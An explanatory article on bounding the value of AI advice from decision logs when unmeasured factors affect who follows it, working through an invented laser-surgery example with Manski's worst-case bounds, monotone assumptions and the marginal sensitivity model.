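# Bounds on the value of AI advice when unmeasured factors affect who follows it

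## Why can the value of AI advice not be read off its results?

An AI advisor is a system that recommends an action to a person, who then decides what to do. For example, someone who wears glasses might ask one whether to have laser eye surgery. A company that runs such a system can record what it recommended to thousands of people, what they chose, and whether they were satisfied months later. These records are generally not enough to determine whether the advice does any good, because people who take advice differ from people who ignore it, often in unrecorded ways, and nobody sees how the other choice would have turned out. Usually, the records can only be used to estimate a range of possible values for the advice, with methods from partial identification, a branch of econometrics.

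The surgery question comes from a 2019 talk by Andreas Stuhlmüller, founder of the research organisation Ought, which published the edited text as *Delegating open-ended cognitive work*. He imagined experts who could answer the question but who care only about the score their answer gets. The score might be a payment for a human expert, or the reward signal in training for a machine. The problem is to set the score so that these experts help as much as an expert who cared about the patient. This is easy for a game of Go, since anyone can count the territory, but hard for the surgery. If one expert answers that the risk of complications outweighs the benefits, and another that the operation will pay for itself within ten years, a patient without medical training cannot tell which answer deserves the higher score.

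A patient can score an expert's advice by its results without understanding the expert's reasoning. Stuhlmüller objected that results can take many years to arrive and can be hard to interpret even then. He proposed scoring the arguments instead, by breaking a hard question into smaller ones that the patient can check. But even if every patient gave a clear and honest verdict within a month, the results alone would not show whether the advice helped. A patient who is happy after surgery might have been just as happy with glasses, in which case the advisor deserves no reward for a result that would have happened anyway.

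### Potential outcomes and hidden factors

Let D be what the person did, with D = 1 for surgery and D = 0 for glasses, and let Y be the outcome, 1 if the person is satisfied and 0 if not. Each person has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with surgery and Y(0) with glasses. The choice matters to a person only if these differ. The log contains Y(1) for those who had surgery and Y(0) for those who did not, but never both for the same person. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

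If the people who had surgery were otherwise just like the people who kept their glasses, we could use each group's outcomes to estimate how the other would have fared. But people chose for themselves, for their own reasons, so the groups may differ. Let X be the context that the log records, such as age and prescription, and let a(X) be the action that the advisor recommends in that context. Let U be everything relevant that the log leaves out, such as how much the glasses get in the way at work, or how the person feels about risk. If U affects both what people do and how things turn out, it is an unmeasured confounder.

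McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, use the same letters for a hiring manager who receives an algorithm's recommendation but has also talked to the applicant. What the manager learned from talking to the applicant is part of U. Analysts often assume such factors away, but *Mind the Gap* (2023), a paper on policies that encourage people to take up a treatment, notes that private information behind human decisions can break this assumption. When the final decision is left to a person, it is often because the person knows things the system does not, and that same knowledge confounds the log.

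### Following advice and giving advice

"The value of the advice" can mean two quantities. The value of following advice is the average outcome if everyone did as the advisor says, written E[Y(a(X))]. The value of giving advice is how much the average outcome changes when people see the advice and then decide for themselves.

The quality of a model's advice can differ widely from the results of the people who use it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave ten medical scenarios to 1,298 people in the UK, who had to choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some had help from one of three 2024 language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use. When given the full scenario directly, the models picked the right course of action in 56.3% of cases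 on average. People using the same models did so in less than 44.2% of cases, no better than the control group. This gap arose partly because users told the models too little and partly because they did not take up good suggestions. Bean and colleagues could score the models' answers directly because doctors had agreed on the right course of action in advance, but a log of real decisions doesn't include the right answers.

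McLaughlin and Spiess connect the two quantities with a simple identity. If the advisor makes a recommendation in every case, then

E[Y(D)] = E[Y(a(X))] + E[Y(D) − Y(a(X))].

The left side is the average outcome when people decide for themselves after seeing the advice. It equals the value of following the advice plus whatever people gain or lose by departing from it. Departing from the advice can hurt, but it can also help when someone uses private knowledge to override a bad recommendation. The paper cites a review of 53 articles that compared people alone, algorithms alone and people assisted by algorithms. The assisted people did best in only 16.

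### A log of 1,000 decisions

An invented example shows the limits of what we can learn from a log. Advisor 1 advised 1,000 people on laser surgery, and all of them saw its advice before deciding.

| Advisor 1's advice | What the person did | People | Satisfied | Share satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | Surgery | 300 | 240 | 80% |
| Surgery | Glasses | 200 | 120 | 60% |
| Glasses | Surgery | 100 | 60 | 60% |
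| Glasses | Glasses | 400 | 300 | 75% |

Of the 700 people who followed the advice, 540 (77%) are satisfied, compared with 180 (60%) of the 300 who did not. This gap of 17 percentage points looks like good evidence for Advisor 1.

Now suppose that the advice is worthless because every person would be as satisfied with surgery as with glasses. Suppose also that 640 of the 1,000 people are easygoing, a trait the log does not record. Easygoing people tend to follow advice, and 90% of them are satisfied with whichever treatment they get, compared with 40% of everyone else. The next table shows how many easygoing people each group would have to contain.

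| Advice and action | People | Easygoing | Satisfied, easygoing | Satisfied, others | Satisfied, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery, had surgery | 300 | 240 | 216 | 24 | 240 |
| Surgery, kept glasses | 200 | 80 | 72 | 48 | 120 |
| Glasses, had surgery | 100 | 40 | 36 | 24 | 60 |
| Glasses, kept glasses | 400 | 280 | 252 | 48 | 300 |

The totals match the log exactly. In this world, 81% of the easygoing people followed the advice but only half of the others did, and that difference alone produces the 17 points. The scenario is plausible.

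A different account fits the log equally well. Suppose that, among people who got the same advice, those who followed it were no different from those who did not. Then 80% of the people advised to have surgery would have been satisfied if they had all had it, and 75% of those advised to keep their glasses would have been satisfied if they had all kept them. Each piece of advice went to half of the people, so the value of following Advisor 1 is 77.5%. In the easygoing world it is 72%, the same as the value of following any other advice. The log determines the left side of the identity above, since 720 of the 1,000 people are satisfied, but not the split on the right, which could be 72 plus 0 or 77.5 minus 5.5.

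The log also does not contain the value of giving the advice. All 1,000 people saw the advice, so the log does not record what they would have done without it or how satisfied they would have been.

This log, like any other of its kind, can be explained by a story in which the advice is worthless. The economist Charles Manski gives the general result in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (2006) that records of what people did and how they fared are always consistent with the hypothesis that outcomes have the same distribution under every action. He adds that young people face the same problem when they decide whether to stay in school by looking at how their friends and relatives fared.

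A well-known real example is the Coronary Drug Project, a trial of heart drugs in the 1960s and 1970s. Among the 2,787 male heart attack survivors given a placebo, five-year survival was 10.9 percentage points higher for those who took it regularly than for those who did not. Murray and Hernán (2018), in *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, adjusted for 39 characteristics measured at the start and for changes in the men's health and habits at later visits. Their estimates of the remaining difference in mortality ran from −0.7 to 4.5 points, all with wide margins of error. So most of the gap came from differences between the men, and with rich enough records an analyst can remove much of it. We can tell that the adjustment worked because a placebo should have no effect on mortality, so the right answer was close to zero. Nobody knows the right answer for Advisor 1,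 so an adjustment there cannot be checked this way.

Other placebo studies had similar results. According to *Why is greater medication adherence associated with better outcomes*, one found that people who took their placebo faithfully fared better even on motor vehicle and workplace accidents.

A similar pattern appeared in a randomised trial of AI advice with 2,302 people in the UK, reported by Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) in *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve...*. Most participants discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, while a control group chatted with it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem reported following the advice, and their well-being had improved more than that of people who had not followed it. But in the control group, people who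 followed tips about hobbies also improved more than those who did not, and overall well-being did not differ between the two groups at that point. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues suggest that a hidden factor such as readiness to change may lead people both to follow advice and to feel better.

The trial does not rule out a benefit from following the advice. In the control group, 59.5% also reported following advice, so discussing a problem raised the share of followers by only about 16 percentage points. If following advice caused the whole 0.11 gap between followers and non-followers on the study's well-being scale, the expected difference between the trial groups would be about 0.02, well within the trial's margin of error.

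### Replaying a second advisor on the old log

Suppose the company builds Advisor 2 and wants to know whether it is better than Advisor 1. An obvious and easy test is to run Advisor 2 on the 1,000 recorded contexts and see what it would have recommended. It agrees with Advisor 1 in 900 cases. In the other 100, the disputed cases, Advisor 1 recommended surgery and Advisor 2 recommends glasses. In these disputed cases, 60 people had surgery, and 45 of them are satisfied. The other 40 kept their glasses, and 20 of them are satisfied.

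If everyone followed the advice, the two advisors' results would be identical in the 900 cases where they agree and could differ only in the 100 where they disagree. In those 100 cases, 75% of the people who had surgery are satisfied, compared with 50% of those who got glasses. Taken at face value, these rates put Advisor 1 ahead by 25 percentage points in the disputed cases, or 2.5 points across all 1,000 cases.

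The face value is doubtful because the 40 people who kept their glasses never saw Advisor 2's recommendation to keep them. They turned down Advisor 1's recommendation of surgery, and may be unusual in some way. If 42 of the 60 surgery patients are easygoing and only 8 of the 40 others are, temperament accounts for the entire difference and the two advisors tie.

Replay also cannot measure the value of giving Advisor 2's advice, because that depends on how people would react to it, and the log contains only their reactions to Advisor 1. McLaughlin and Spiess stress that the response to a single recommendation can depend on the whole rule behind it. For example, a manager may ignore a recommendation to hire from an algorithm that recommends everybody, but take it seriously from one that rarely recommends anyone. Advisor 2 recommends surgery to 400 people, while Advisor 1 recommended it to 500.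 If people notice that Advisor 2 recommends surgery less often, they may react differently even in the 900 cases where the advice is the same. Those cases therefore cancel out when comparing the value of following the two advisors, but may not when comparing the value of giving their advice.

### Why more of the same data do not help

In a log of 1,000 people, chance alone could move the 17-point gap by about 6 points either way. This sampling error shrinks as the log grows. With a million people in the same proportions, the margin would be about 0.2 points.

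More data would not reduce the doubt about what the gap means, because the company sees only one of each additional person's two outcomes. If every number in the two tables were multiplied by 1,000, the easygoing world and the world in which temperament plays no part would both still match the log exactly. The company would know the gap almost perfectly but still could not tell whether the value of following Advisor 1 is 72% or 77.5%.

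Econometricians call this an identification problem. The economist Tjalling Koopmans separated such problems from those caused by finite samples in 1949, when he proposed asking what one could learn from perfect knowledge of the distribution that generates the data. Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, writes that more data of the same kind cannot solve an identification problem, and that only stronger assumptions or different kinds of data can ease it. A questionnaire on temperament would provide a different kind of data, since it would move one factor from the unmeasured ones (U) to the measured ones (X). An experiment that randomly chose who sees the advice would also provide a different kind. The same problem affects the records that AI developers keep about their own systems. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Methods for LLM Development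 and Evaluation*, describe a service that sends harder questions to a larger language model, which makes that model look worse in the logs than it is.

Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, describes partial identification, in which unlimited data would narrow a quantity to a set smaller than the full range of possibilities but larger than a single point. For a long time researchers treated identification as all or nothing, as if data and assumptions either determined a quantity exactly or gave no information about it. The value of following Advisor 1 is partially identified. The log contains the outcome of following the advice for the 700 people who followed it, but not the outcome the other 300 would have had if they had followed it. The ends of the interval come from assuming that this missing outcome is as bad as possible, and then as good as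 possible.

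## What do the logs show with no assumption about hidden factors?

Based on the log alone, the value of following Advisor 1's advice is between 54% and 84%. *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects* (Manski, 1990) derived such intervals for medical and social treatments, and the same steps work for advice.

Start by splitting everyone into the people who did as advised (D = a, writing a for a(X)) and the people who did something else (D ≠ a). The average outcome if everyone followed the advice is a weighted average over the two groups:

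E[Y(a)] = E[Y(a) | D = a] · P(D = a) + E[Y(a) | D ≠ a] · P(D ≠ a).

People who followed the advice experienced Y(a), so the first product is P(Y = 1, D = a), the share of all people who followed the advice and are satisfied. The log contains this share and P(D ≠ a), the share who did not follow the advice. The only missing number is E[Y(a) | D ≠ a], the fraction of that second group who would have been satisfied had they followed the advice.

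That number is a share of people, so it cannot be below 0 or above 1. Putting in 0 and then 1 gives the worst-case bounds:

P(Y = 1, D = a) ≤ E[Y(a)] ≤ P(Y = 1, D = a) + P(D ≠ a).

The width of the interval is P(D ≠ a), the share of people who did not follow the advice. For Advisor 1, 540 of the 1,000 people followed the advice and are satisfied, and 300 did not follow it, so the interval runs from 0.54 to 0.84. Since 72% of people are satisfied now, having everyone follow the advice would change satisfaction by between −18 and +12 percentage points. These limits come from the 300 people who did not follow the advice, because only they would act differently. Of these, 180 are satisfied and 120 are not, so at worst 180 fewer people would be satisfied, and at best 120 more would be.

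These bounds are sharp, meaning no narrower interval is possible without further assumptions or different data. The log is consistent with all 300 people being dissatisfied had they followed the advice, and also with all 300 being satisfied. Splitting people by age or prescription does not narrow the interval, because the widths for the separate groups average to 0.30. Sampling error adds about 3 points of uncertainty at the lower end and 2 at the upper end. A larger log would reduce that error but not the 30-point gap between the bounds.

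The interval can be narrow even when the advice has no value. If an advisor always recommended what people were going to do anyway, the interval's width and the gain would both be zero.

### Why a comparison always includes zero

The interval for Advisor 1's gain includes zero, as would the interval for any difference between two policies when the log contains each person's outcome only under the action that person took. Such a log always fits a world in which, as in the easygoing one, every unseen outcome equals the logged one. In that world, the choice of action doesn't affect anyone's outcome, so all policies have the same value and the difference between any two is zero. An interval that covers every possibility consistent with the log must therefore include zero.

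The proof holds for any number of people or actions, and however much context the company records. It requires that outcomes could be the same whichever action is taken. A trial of an algorithm in a court, discussed later, scored decisions differently, and bounds without assumptions about hidden factors can exclude zero there.

For example, suppose that in the 100 disputed cases, all 60 people who had surgery would have been satisfied with glasses, and none of the 40 who kept their glasses would have been satisfied with surgery. Then Advisor 2's recommendation of glasses would satisfy 80 of the 100 people, and Advisor 1's recommendation of surgery would satisfy 45. Under the opposite assumptions, surgery would satisfy 85 and glasses 20. Across all 1,000 cases, Advisor 1's lead is therefore between −3.5 and +6.5 points.

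Manski (1992), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, gives the corresponding result for assigning everyone one treatment rather than another. With no data, the difference between surgery for all and glasses for all could be anywhere from −100 to +100 points. With the log, it lies between −52 and +48. When there are two treatments, the data always cut the range in half, but the range still includes zero, so the data alone can't show which treatment is better.

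So a company cannot tell from such a log alone which of two advisors is better, or whether either is better than leaving people to their own choices. But it can sometimes rule out a large benefit. If Advisor 1 were worth its price only with a lead of at least 7 points over Advisor 2, the company could reject it without assuming anything about hidden factors.

### Other outcomes and more actions

Satisfaction is a yes-or-no outcome, so its limits are obvious. For other outcomes, an analyst has to supply a lowest possible value K₀ and a highest possible value K₁, and the width becomes (K₁ − K₀) · P(D ≠ a). If people rated their eyesight from 0 to 100, Advisor 1's interval would be 30 rating points wide. The money a person gained or lost over ten years has no natural limits, so the analyst would have to assume a range, and doubling that range would double the width. Without any limits, the log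 can't narrow down the average, because the unseen outcomes could give it any value.

Medians can be bounded however extreme the unseen outcomes are. When 70% of people follow the advice, Manski's 1992 results imply that the median outcome if everyone followed must lie between the 29th and 71st percentiles of the followers' outcomes. Manski thinks researchers overlooked this for so long partly because they were preoccupied with averages. They knew that nothing could be learned about the average of an unlimited outcome, and wrongly concluded that nothing could be learned at all.

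The interval also tends to be wider when there are more than two possible actions, because fewer people do exactly as advised. Suppose Advisor 1 had recommended one particular type of laser surgery, and only 100 of the 300 people who followed its advice to have surgery had that type. The number of people who did exactly as advised would fall from 700 to 500, and the interval's width would rise from 0.30 to 0.50. With open-ended advice, such as a plan for changing careers, hardly anyone does exactly what the advisor described, so the interval can cover nearly the whole range from 0 to 1.

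The bounds on comparisons between actions are also wide. If people are split evenly among ten actions, the log contains the outcome of any one action for only a tenth of them. The interval for the difference between two actions is then 180 points wide, out of a possible 200. Analysts can narrow it by treating similar actions as the same, but this assumes that the differences between those actions don't matter.

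Hruza, Morzywołek and colleagues (2025), in *Partial Identification Learning with Categorical Treatments for Individualized Treatment Rules*, study rules that use bounds to choose among several treatments. They prove that, on average, a rule's worst-case loss differs from its true loss relative to the best choice by at most the width of the chosen treatment's interval plus the widest interval among the alternatives. When most actions are rare, both widths are close to their maximum, so the guarantee rules out very little.

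### Assuming only a direction

Assuming that followers are just like everyone else would give an exact answer, but that is a strong assumption. Manski and Pepper (2008), in *More on Monotone Instrumental Variables*, analyse weaker assumptions about only which of two quantities is larger. We can apply these to advice by defining the treatment as following the advice. With two possible actions, each person has one outcome if they follow the advice and another if they do the opposite.

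Monotone treatment response is the assumption that more treatment never makes anyone's outcome worse. For advice, this means that nobody would do worse by following it than by departing from it. The 180 satisfied people who departed would then have been satisfied either way, which raises the lower end of Advisor 1's interval from 0.54 to 0.72. The gain now lies between 0 and +12 points, but the lower end is 0 only because the assumption rules out a loss. The assumption is also hard to believe, since a single person who follows the advice and regrets the surgery would violate it. Manski's 1992 paper suggests that a similar assumption may be warranted when comparing how long cancer patients live with chemotherapy and with a placebo, but even there, a treatment that helps most patients can shorten some lives.

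Monotone treatment selection concerns who takes the treatment. It allows advice to harm people, but assumes that followers would do at least as well on average as the others if both groups followed the advice, and also if both groups departed from it. Among the people whom Advisor 1 told to have surgery, 80% of those who had it are satisfied. Under the assumption, at most 80% of the 200 who kept their glasses would have been satisfied with surgery, or 160 people. Among those told to keep their glasses, the corresponding limit is 75% of the 100 who had surgery, or 75 people. At most 235 of the 300 departures would therefore have ended well had those people followed the advice, and the interval becomes

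0.54 ≤ E[Y(a)] ≤ 0.54 + 0.235 = 0.775.

The gain lies between −18 and +5.5 points. Assuming that followers and non-followers do not differ at all also gave 77.5% earlier, but under the weaker assumption that figure is an upper bound.

The Coronary Drug Project and the trial of AI advice both suggest that the assumption is plausible, since the people who complied in each seem to be those who would have done better anyway.

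The opposite can also happen. People who are comfortable and healthy may ignore advice because they would be fine either way, while people in trouble follow it closely. An ideal candidate for surgery may turn it down because of the price. If there are many people like this, those who didn't follow the advice would have done better with it than the followers did, and the ceiling is wrong.

Private knowledge can conflict with part of the assumption without undermining the ceiling of 77.5%. Suppose a man turns down surgery because he has dry eyes, which he never mentioned to the advisor. He would probably have done badly with surgery, which fits the ceiling. He may also do unusually well with glasses, which would conflict with the part of the assumption about departing from the advice, but the ceiling does not depend on that part. We cannot tell from the log whether the ceiling holds.

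The two assumptions together give an interval from 0.72 to 0.775. They also imply that followers are at least as satisfied as people who departed from the advice, since those who departed would have done at least as well by following it, and followers did at least as well as that. An analyst can check this in the log, and it holds. Among people told to have surgery, 80% of followers were satisfied, compared with 60% of the others. Among people told to keep their glasses, the figures were 75% and 60%. Passing this check proves little, because it is passed both in the easygoing world, where the advice is worthless, and in the world where temperament plays no part. These two worlds are at opposite ends of the interval.

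Manski and Pepper also define monotone instruments. An ordinary instrument divides people into groups that would have the same average outcome under any given action. Randomly choosing who sees the advice can create such groups. A monotone instrument only has to order the groups by their average outcome. General health might be one, if healthier people would on average be at least as satisfied with either treatment. A lower bound on one group's average satisfaction with a treatment then also applies to every healthier group, and an upper bound also applies to every less healthy group.

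Suppose the worst-case intervals for people in poor, fair and good health are 0.4–0.7, 0.2–0.6 and 0.5–1. The ordering narrows both of the first two intervals to 0.4–0.6 and leaves the third unchanged. If the groups are equally large, the interval for the overall average narrows from 0.37–0.77 to 0.43–0.73. Manski uses the same three intervals for the patients of three clinicians, but assumes that survival would be the same in each group. Only the values in all three intervals, 0.5–0.6, then remain possible.

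Ordering the groups by health helps here because the ends of their bounds don't all rise with health. If they did, the ordering would change nothing. In a finite sample, the resulting interval tends to be too narrow, because it uses the highest of several estimated lower ends and the lowest of several estimated upper ends.

The gains can be small in practice. Manski and Pepper, in *Monotone Instrumental Variables with an Application to the Returns to Schooling*, used US survey data to study how schooling affects wages, with aptitude test scores as the monotone instrument. The monotone instrument assumption alone narrowed the bounds very little. The bounds became fairly tight only when Manski and Pepper also assumed monotone response and monotone selection.

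### Are the bounds too wide to use?

People complained that such bounds were too wide even before the modern literature on them. In 1954 the statistician William Cochran and two colleagues suggested a worst-case calculation for surveys in which some people do not respond. Manski recounts that by 1977 Cochran had decided the resulting errors were too large to be useful. When Manski presented some of his early bounds at a conference in 1988, the econometrician Jerry Hausman objected that clients need a single number and cannot be given a range. In *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*, Manski (2018) treats this reaction as typical.

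A wide interval can also lead to odd decisions. D'Adamo (2022), in *Orthogonal Policy Learning Under Ambiguity*, applied several decision rules to data from a US study of job training. Two of the rules, which are based on the worst possibility within the bounds, assigned training to nobody.

Manski argues that the width of the bounds comes from the data, and that an analyst who reports a single number gets the extra precision from assumptions. Under his Law of Decreasing Credibility, conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them become stronger. A client's insistence on one number does not make that number more believable. In a 2018 paper, Manski considers the argument that people cannot cope with uncertainty and finds the evidence for it weak. He also accepts that a single number simplifies decisions, but the decisions may be worse if the number is wrong.

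A wide interval can be useful, as it was in correcting the mistaken conclusion that wearing face masks did little in a trial during the COVID-19 pandemic. The trial found no statistically significant benefit from recommending masks, but some people did not follow the recommendation and some outcomes were missing. *On the Use of Nonparametric Bounds for Causal Effects* calculated worst-case bounds and found that the trial could not rule out even a moderate benefit from wearing a mask.

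Still, the critics have a point about the ends of the interval. The value of following Advisor 1 could be 54% only if all 300 people who departed from its advice would have been dissatisfied had they followed it. Hardly anyone would believe that, since 77% of the followers are satisfied. In *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, Dominitz and Manski (2026) also warn decision makers against both "incredible certitude", which relies on wrong information, and "nihilism", which ignores credible information. Assuming too much can make an option look clearly inferior when it is not, as *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes, and assuming too little can keep a bad option in contention.

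Deciding what counts as credible is difficult. Dominitz and Manski admit that their advice is too loose to apply directly and that "credible" is hard to define. Manski once looked it up in the Oxford English Dictionary and found it defined as "believable", which was in turn defined as "credible". The Law of Decreasing Credibility implies that the interval from 0.54 to 0.84 is more credible than the one from 0.54 to 0.775, because the second requires an additional assumption. But the law does not show how much credibility is lost, or whether monotone selection is easier to believe than monotone response.

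One compromise is to assume that two groups differ by at most a stated amount. Dominitz and Manski call this a bounded variation assumption. They discuss research on the death penalty and handgun laws, where analysts often assume that two groups, two dates or two trends are exactly alike. Each of these assumptions gives a single estimate, but the estimates generally disagree. Allowing a limited difference gives an interval instead.

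Suppose that the people who departed from Advisor 1's advice would, if they had followed it, have had a satisfaction rate within 20 points of the rate among followers who got the same advice. The value of following the advice then lies between 71.5% and 83.5%, and the gain between −0.5 and +11.5 points. With a limit of 10 points, the gain lies between +2.5 and +8.5 points. The gain is definitely positive for any limit below about 18 points, but the log doesn't show whether the real difference is that small. An analyst could instead use the factor Λ to limit how strongly hidden factors affect people's choices, but would then have to defend a value for Λ.

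## How far does a limit on hidden confounding narrow the interval?

If hidden factors can at most double or halve anyone's odds of having surgery, Advisor 1's lead over Advisor 2 in the disputed cases lies between 0 and 45 percentage points. With no limit, it lies between −35 and +65. The narrower interval assumes the marginal sensitivity model, which the statistician Zhiqiang Tan proposed in 2006.

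Let e(X) be the propensity for surgery, meaning the probability that a person with recorded context X has it. Let e(X, U) be the same probability once we also know the hidden factors U. The model assumes that recording U would remove all the confounding, and that for every person

1/Λ ≤ [e(X, U) / (1 − e(X, U))] ÷ [e(X) / (1 − e(X))] ≤ Λ.

Each square bracket contains the odds of having surgery. We assume for simplicity that all 100 people in the disputed cases have the same recorded context. Of these, 60 had surgery and 40 did not, so the odds are 1.5 to 1. With Λ = 2, hidden factors could put one person's odds as low as 0.75 and another's as high as 3, or probabilities of 43% and 75%. With Λ = 1, hidden factors do not affect choices, and as Λ grows without limit, the bounds approach the worst-case bounds.

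The model limits only how strongly hidden factors affect what people do. Their effect on satisfaction can be of any size, and the analyst does not have to identify or count them.

### From choices to outcomes

Let p be the share of people who were satisfied among those who took an action, and q the share who would have been satisfied among those who did not take it, if they had. We can compute p from the log, but not q. We can get from Λ to a range for q by letting U be the potential outcome itself, a simplification that Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya (2017) credit to the statistician James Robins in *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap*.

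Consider the people who would be satisfied with surgery. Under the model, their odds of having it differ from the overall odds by a factor of at most Λ. By Bayes' rule, that factor is p/q:

[P(D = 1 | Y(1) = 1) / P(D = 0 | Y(1) = 1)] ÷ [P(D = 1) / P(D = 0)] = P(Y(1) = 1 | D = 1) / P(Y(1) = 1 | D = 0) = p/q.

So q lies between p/Λ and Λp. The same argument applies to the people who would be dissatisfied with surgery, whose factor is (1 − p)/(1 − q). This puts q between 1 − Λ(1 − p) and 1 − (1 − p)/Λ. Both conditions must hold, so

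max(p/Λ, 1 − Λ(1 − p)) ≤ q ≤ min(Λp, 1 − (1 − p)/Λ).

In the disputed cases, 75% of the 60 surgery patients are satisfied. With Λ = 2, between 50% and 87.5% of the 40 people who kept their glasses would have been satisfied with surgery, so surgery for all 100 would satisfy between 65 and 80 people. Half of those 40 are satisfied with their glasses, so between 25% and 75% of the surgery patients would have been satisfied with glasses. Glasses for all 100 would satisfy between 35 and 65 people. Advisor 1 recommended surgery in these cases and Advisor 2 recommended glasses, so Advisor 1's lead is at least 65 − 65 = 0 and at most 80 − 35 = 45 points.

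| Λ | Satisfied with surgery, among the 40 who kept glasses | Satisfied with glasses, among the 60 who had surgery | Advisor 1's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 50% | +25 |
| 1.5 | 62.5% to 83.3% | 33.3% to 66.7% | +10 to +38 |
| 2 | 50% to 87.5% | 25% to 75% | 0 to +45 |
| 3 | 25% to 91.7% | 16.7% to 83.3% | −15 to +52 |
| No limit | 0% to 100% | 0% to 100% | −35 to +65 |

The lead across all 1,000 cases is a tenth of these figures, because the advisors agree in the other 900. A comparison's tipping point is the smallest Λ at which its interval reaches zero, which here is 2.

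These calculations combine the worst case for surgery with the best case for glasses. Dorn and Guo (2021) proved in *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing* that, under this model, a single set of hidden factors can always produce both extremes, so combining them does not make the interval for the difference too wide.

We can check this at the tipping point. Suppose that either treatment would satisfy the same 65 of the 100 people and neither would satisfy the other 35. It then follows from the log that 45 of the 65 had surgery and 20 did not, so their odds of surgery are 2.25, or 1.5 times the overall odds. Among the 35, the odds are 15 to 20, or half the overall odds. No one's odds differ from the overall odds by more than a factor of 2. This is the case from the previous section where every unseen outcome equals the logged one, and Λ = 2 is just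 large enough to allow it.

The earlier temperament example requires a larger Λ, because the easygoing people in it have 42 to 8 odds of surgery, 3.5 times the overall odds. Temperament has to affect choices this much because it predicts satisfaction only imperfectly, whereas the hidden factor at the tipping point determines satisfaction completely. So someone who doubts Advisor 1's lead because of temperament alone has to believe that its effect on choices is well above the tipping point.

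When Λ = 2, the same formula narrows the interval for the value of following Advisor 1's advice from 54%–84% to 71%–81%, so the gain lies between −1 and +9 points. The tipping point for this comparison is about Λ = 1.85.

Recording more about people can also narrow the interval here, although it did not narrow the worst-case interval. Suppose half of those who took an action are satisfied. With Λ = 2, the range for the others is 25% to 75%. Now suppose a questionnaire splits people into two equal groups, with satisfaction rates of 90% and 10%. The same Λ gives 80% to 95% in one group and 5% to 20% in the other, for an average of 42.5% to 57.5%. Hidden factors can bias the estimate less when the recorded ones predict outcomes well. Dorn and Guo note that if the recorded context and the action predicted the outcome perfectly, the average effect would be known exactly for any Λ.

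### Estimating the interval

Real records contain many different contexts, so an analyst has to estimate the propensities. When there are no hidden factors, a common method is inverse propensity weighting, which counts each surgery patient 1/e(X) times to stand in for similar people who kept their glasses. In the disputed cases, each of the 60 surgery patients would count 1.67 times. When there are hidden factors, the right weight is 1/e(X, U), which nobody knows, but Λ limits it. With Λ = 2, each of these weights must lie between 1.33 and 2.33.

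Zhao and colleagues find the highest and lowest weighted averages that weights within these limits can give. This problem is a linear fractional program, which a computer can solve quickly. To account for sampling error, they use a percentile bootstrap. They draw many new samples from the data with replacement, recompute both ends of the interval each time, and take a low percentile of the lower ends and a high percentile of the upper ends. Unlike this method, previous methods for weighted estimates usually required a specific formula for how the hidden factor worked.

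The resulting intervals are too wide, even with unlimited data. In the disputed cases, the highest average for surgery comes from giving the 45 satisfied patients a weight of 2.33 and the other 15 a weight of 1.33. These weights add up to 125, but the patients represent only 100 people. Because the method divides by 125, it gives a maximum satisfaction rate of 84% if everyone had surgery, whereas the true maximum is 80%. The interval for Advisor 1's lead becomes −6 to +54 instead of 0 to +45, and the tipping point appears to be about 1.7 instead of 2. An analyst could conclude that the lead is more fragile than it is.

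The same problem arises for every recorded context, since the weights have to add up correctly within each one. Dorn and Guo give an example in which half of the people at every value of X take a treatment. The earlier method allows the true propensity to be one third for everyone with X below zero and two thirds for everyone else, which satisfies the limit on the odds but contradicts the records. With Λ = 2, the sharp interval for the average treated outcome is ±0.27. The earlier interval is at least √(σ² + 1) times as wide, where σ is the standard deviation of X, so its width grows without limit as σ increases.

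Tan had noticed these extra conditions but thought it impractical to use them all, because there are infinitely many. Dorn and Guo proved that one is enough. The highest average comes from giving the heaviest weight to people whose outcomes are above a cutoff and the lightest weight to those below it. The cutoff is the Λ/(Λ + 1) quantile of outcomes among people with the same context and action. With Λ = 2, the heaviest weights go to the top third.

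Their method, quantile balancing, estimates this quantile for each context, then allows only weights that give the treated group the same average quantile as the whole population. If the estimated quantiles are wrong, the interval is too wide in large samples, which is the safer error. In smaller samples it can still be too narrow. In one simulation with 500 observations, intervals meant to have 90% coverage had about 85%.

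Dorn and Guo's guarantees for the estimator assume a continuous outcome, such as a rating of eyesight, but their results on what the data can determine also cover yes-or-no outcomes. *Doubly-Valid/Doubly-Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Inference with Unmeasured Confounding* (Dorn, Guo and Kallus, 2021) develops another estimator of the sharp bounds. Others have extended the model to continuous treatments, such as doses, according to *Causal Inference on Networks under Misspecified Exposure Mappings* (2026).

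### Limits on pairs of people and on outcomes

Tan's model adapts an older one by the statistician Paul Rosenbaum, in which the odds of taking an action differ by a factor of at most Γ between any two people with the same recorded context. Tan's model compares each person's odds with the average instead. In the world where 65 people would be satisfied with either treatment, their odds of surgery are 2.25 and the other 35 people's are 0.75, so Γ is 3. The tipping point for the same comparison is therefore 2 on Tan's scale and 3 on Rosenbaum's. In general, a limit of Γ implies that Λ is at most Γ, and a limit of Λ implies that Γ is at most Λ².

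Zhao and colleagues say that Rosenbaum's framework works only for studies that match treated people with similar untreated ones, and that to give a confidence interval for the average effect, it usually requires the treatment to have the same effect on everyone. Later work has used Γ outside matched studies, but the resulting interval for a difference may not be sharp without a further assumption, because its two extremes may not be possible at once.

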